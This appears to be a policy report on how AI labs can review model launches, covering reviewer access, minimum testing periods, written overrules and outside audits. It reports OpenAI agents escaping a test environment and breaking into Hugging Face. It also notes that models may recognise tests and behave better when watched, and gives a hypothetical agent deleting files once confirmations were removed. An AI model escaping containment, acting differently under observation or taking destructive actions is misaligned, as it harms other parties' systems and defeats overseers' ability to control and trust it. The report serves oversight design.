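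### Giving reviewers evidence and a reason to use it

A reviewer who sees only a summary depends on the judgement of whoever wrote it. The FAA's staff could not ask about the Boeing pilot's slow response because they had never heard of it. A lab's reviewers should therefore have access to the transcripts, the failed runs and the model itself, and be able to run their own tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outside assessors the same access as employees who do similar work, and want labs to give a reason whenever they refuse a request. The main drawback is the security risk, since more people will see the lab's secrets.

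Access is of little use to reviewers who don't have time to examine what they are given. In July and August 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and request fuller transcripts, but they could not query the model involved. They had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

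annawang proposes a testing period that no launch date can shorten. A lab would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of each substantially more capable model, and for a fixed number of days afterwards staff could use that model only for safety testing. The period might start at 10 days and eventually rise to 90, and the lab could keep training in the meantime. If the lab produced a better model every 30 days, a 10-day wait would hardly trouble its staff, but with a 90-day wait the newest model they could use would be three generations old. That could be expensive for a lab that relies on its own models for research. GPT-4's testers found some dangers only after two months, which supports a long wait, but nobody has measured how much each extra week reveals.

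A deployment review also needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American scheme in which a federal testing body, CAISI, must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may go ahead, so a staff shortage would have the same effect as an approval. In a lab, an unfinished review should block the launch until an executive overrules it in writing. OpenAI worries that its safety group could "filibuster" a decision, and the executive's power to overrule would prevent that without treating an unfinished review as an approval.

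The best experimental evidence concerns pay and careers. Auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate under rules that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. A lab could have a board committee set reviewers' pay and decide whether to promote or dismiss them, but reviewers who own shares would still have a financial interest in launches. A reviewer who owns $2 million of stock and expects a successful launch to raise its value by 5% stands to gain $100,000 if she approves the launch and it succeeds, whoever her manager is. The lab could pay her only in cash, but it might then struggle to recruit people who understand its models.

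A reviewer who hopes to join a product team next year may have a reason to approve its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for auditors who move into industry and for people who move the other way. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. A lab could apply a shorter version to moves between its own departments. A cooling-off period doesn't make a reviewer diligent, because someone with no reason to approve a model may also have no reason to read about it. The new rules for pollution auditors in Gujarat included random rechecks and, in the second year, higher pay for accuracy.

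Planting flaws in the material under review could make reviewers more careful. Two trusted employees might put a flawed test result in a report, see whether the reviewers noticed, and reveal the flaw before any decision took effect. The GAO's fake medical device showed that such a test can expose failures at a review board in good standing, but not that it makes reviewers more careful afterwards. Labs also have few large reviews to test. If reviewers caught all six flaws planted over three years, they could still, at the 95% confidence level, be missing almost 40% of similar flaws. A lab would learn faster by planting flaws in smaller reviews, such as those of prompt changes. Each test takes up reviewers' time, and some reviewers will resent that.

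### Making a finding last

An executive who overrules the reviewers should write down the evidence or argument that persuaded her. The lab should keep the reviewers' view, including any dissent, with her explanation and send both to the board's safety committee before the launch. OpenAI already has such a committee overseeing these decisions, so most of what this process needs is in place there.

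Writing a page of reasons takes an hour, but it could lead to much larger legal costs, because a recorded objection would help anyone who later sued. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. To avoid that risk, some executives would settle disagreements in conversation before anyone wrote them down. The evidence that written reasons improve decisions is weak, but they would at least let a later investigator find out who had objected, which was hard to establish from the disputed minutes of OpenAI's board.

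Each exception should have an end date and a list of the facts it depends on, because an exception that never ends can gradually become the rule, as happened with the space shuttle's damaged seals. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold. For example, reviewers might let 50 engineers use an agent for 60 days without a second system checking its actions, on condition that the agent cannot reach the internet. If someone connects it on day 20, the permission should end that day. The release system can enforce this if someone has recorded the condition in a form software can check. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm expiry dates prevent, and Facebook's failed 90-day limit on apps shows that automatic cut-offs need testing too. Even a cut-off that works may interrupt people's work at a bad moment.

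Reviewers get better at judging danger only if they find out when they were wrong. Before each release, they could write down the probability of a few events that will be easy to check, such as outsiders getting past the cybersecurity filters within 30 days. A common way to score a prediction is:

(probability given − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

A reviewer who predicts a 20% chance that the filters will fail scores 0.04 if they hold and 0.64 if they fail, where lower is better. After 50 predictions, the lab would have a fair idea of which reviewers tend to be overconfident. Griffin and Tang used a similar idea when they compared two teams' judgements of debt with later downgrades. Someone other than the reviewers should choose the questions, because reviewers may pick easy ones. The exercise might take an hour per release. It would teach reviewers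 about ordinary failures but very little about catastrophes.

### Why outside approval looks useless in software and valuable in Gujarat

The evidence for these features seems to conflict. DORA's surveys found no sign that approval by outsiders reduces software failures, and DORA recommends review by close colleagues. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported far more accurately when they no longer depended on the people they audited. A lab might let teams approve their own models if it followed only DORA, or give the decision to outsiders if it followed only the trial.

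The findings conflict partly because they concern different outcomes. DORA asked how often changes failed, while the economists in Gujarat mainly measured whether reports were true. Reports became far more truthful, but the plants met the legal limits barely more often, so independence helped much less on the outcome closest to DORA's. The trial also deserves more weight than DORA's findings because it assigned the rules at random.

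Most of what remains can be explained by what each kind of reviewer lacked. To stop something dangerous, a reviewer must recognise the problem and then be willing to report it:

chance of catching a problem = chance of recognising it × chance of reporting it once recognised

Invented figures show how much depends on the smaller of the two:

| Reviewer | Recognises the problem | Reports it | Catches it |
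|---|---|---|---|
| Software board | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Colleague who knows the code | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Auditor chosen by the factory | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Auditor assigned at random | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Independent lab reviewer with raw data | 60% | 90% | 54% |

DORA warns that people on a central board may be too far from a change to understand its implications. Even perfect independence would raise this board's catch rate only from 9.5% to 10%. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor could measure the dust in a chimney but might lose a client by reporting it, so independence addressed the main weakness. The new fee also improved information because it was high enough to pay for real measurements. The later bonus for accuracy seems to have had a separate effect, so incentives mattered too.

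A lab can easily end up with reviewers who lack either knowledge of the model or the freedom to object to its launch. The engineers who built the model know it best but have the most to lose from a delay, while an outside director can object freely but may not understand the test logs. The lab should therefore have people who know the model supply the evidence, and people whose careers don't depend on the launch judge that evidence.

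The frequency and reversibility of failures matter too, because a lab can learn about a model by releasing it and watching. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of a serious fault, and a two-week review would catch half of such faults but cost $70 million in lost sales. If the model is a chatbot on the lab's own servers, engineers might fix the fault after it had done $50 million of damage, so the review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 million = $500,000 on average and isn't worth the delay. If the lab publishes the weights, which nobody can recall, the same fault might do $10 billion of damage. The review then saves $100 million on average, so the lab should wait.

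A lab should treat a minor prompt edit as DORA would treat a software change, with a colleague's approval, automatic tests and a quick way to undo it. Publishing weights, or giving an agent the power to damage other people's systems, calls for something closer to an independent audit. The level of review should depend on whether the lab can undo the harm as well as the release, because switching off a model doesn't retrieve dangerous instructions that somebody has already copied.

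### One launch and four ways round the review

Suppose a lab plans a June launch for an agent that can run a company's computers for days at a time. In April, a business partner asks to try it with 10,000 of its own customers. The lab counts partner access as deployment, and its release system blocks access because no approval covers those customers. The partner settles for a trial with 20 of its engineers after a short review. If the partner had already held a copy of the weights, the release system could not have stopped it, and the lab would have had to rely on their contract and its own willingness to enforce it.

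In early May the product manager claims an exemption because the agent is only a fine-tuned version of a model that the reviewers approved in January. The reviewer on duty refuses because test results show that the new model keeps going on a task for three days, while the old one usually lost track after two hours. She could see this difference only because someone had tested long tasks. Without that test, the manager would probably have got her exemption, and both women might have believed it was justified.

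Training then finishes late, which leaves one week for testing instead of eight. With the odds from the GPT-4o example, the chance of finding a particular danger before launch falls from 83% to 20%. The minimum testing period blocks the launch, and the reviewers refuse to shorten it. The chief executive overrules them, writes that a rival is about to release a similar product, and limits the agent to 500 customers while testing continues for seven more weeks. The board's committee receives her reasons and the reviewers' objection. Her permission expires after the seven weeks, so a wider release will need a new decision. Those 500 customers still face a danger that testers may not have found, and if it appears only when thousands of agents interact, the extra weeks may not reveal it.

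Two days after the approval, an engineer adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to stop asking customers for confirmation, because they had complained about the questions. The line looks harmless, but the prompt no longer matches the approved version, so the release system holds it back while a colleague reads it and automatic tests run. In the tests, the agent deletes files that it used to ask about, and the colleague rejects the change. This check covers only text that the lab controls, so a customer can still give the agent much the same instruction without anyone at the lab reading it first.

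Even if each of these four safeguards independently works nine times in ten, all four will work in only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of such launches, and at least one problem will get through in the rest. If the safeguards share a weakness, such as one administrator who can edit every record, a single mistake could defeat them all.

### What researchers have proposed for labs

Many published proposals add people who check the reviewers. An internal audit team is part of the company but reports to its board of directors. It would check whether the review works, for example by comparing the list of models in use with the list of approvals or by running the seeded tests, but it would not decide on launches. The team can see more than most outsiders, but the company still pays its members.

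An ethics board brings in outsiders, who may ask whether a product should exist at all. Stanford's panel raised many risks that AI researchers had not mentioned. Experience with medical boards suggests that members will spend their time on whatever they can judge from the documents in front of them, so a lab's board would need expert help and test data as well as distinguished members. It would also need a way to withhold the model, which OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board lacked.

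Safety cases change what reviewers read and give an independent reviewer a set of claims to challenge. OpenAI wants safety cases for training to cover the technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and how staff investigate misbehaviour. A substantive review still depends heavily on finding a reviewer who gains nothing from agreeing with the lab.

Proposals for outside assessors call for the most independence. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also propose letting auditors choose their own measures and preventing companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would create a body to audit the auditors, partly to keep auditing from becoming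 a "checkbox exercise".

Charnock and colleagues would put assessors inside the lab. In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is direct evidence, though from only one person at one company, that an outsider with an insider's access can find problems that insiders have missed. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a route to the board for serious concerns that remain unresolved. The lab could redact sensitive details but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the assessors would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. OpenAI includes cooling-off periods in its own pilot.

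Governments could run the assessments themselves. There are only about five frontier labs, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government assessor might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment and a "power to stop" among the gaps in regulation. Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. If the developer chooses and pays this auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old audit rules.

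### Delay, competition and false assurance

All of this takes time in an industry where a few weeks can matter. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones. But incidents also cause delays. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Suppose an incident delays a lab by 60 days, and better reviews cut the chance of one from 30% a year to 10%. The reviews would save an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 days a year. A lab that cared only about speed could therefore accept up to 12 days of extra review a year, and one that also counted the harm to other people should accept more.

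Competition makes labs less willing to wait. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. That condition is sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether a release meets it, so the least careful developer could lower everyone's standard. Voluntary scrutiny also puts cooperative labs at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that labs take on legal and reputational risks when they admit assessors and avoid those risks when they refuse. A law that applied to every lab in its jurisdiction would remove much of this disadvantage among them.

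An impressive review may also persuade outsiders to stop asking questions. All twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 described some form of accountability, but only nine gave conditions for halting deployment. Selective publication could make matters worse. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish anything. If 50 of 100 assessments found serious problems and developers withdrew from 40 of those, the public would see 60 reports, of which 50, or 83%, were favourable. A developer that withdraws should at least have to announce it.

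### What does not carry over from older fields

A British bank that makes nearly 3,000 major software changes a year can find out fairly quickly whether a new procedure reduces failures. A lab might release ten important models a year. If better reviews cut the chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10% per release, the lab would expect one incident a year instead of two, and luck could easily hide or reverse the difference. Labs could learn faster by sharing their results and counting near misses, such as harmful actions that a monitor stopped. They can't wait for the worst harms to happen before judging their reviews, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether reviewers catch planted flaws.

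A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind that report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Test results could therefore mislead even reviewers who have plenty of time, raw data and no stake in the launch. A lab can rely less on those results by giving a new model few permissions and few users at first, and by keeping the power to withdraw it.
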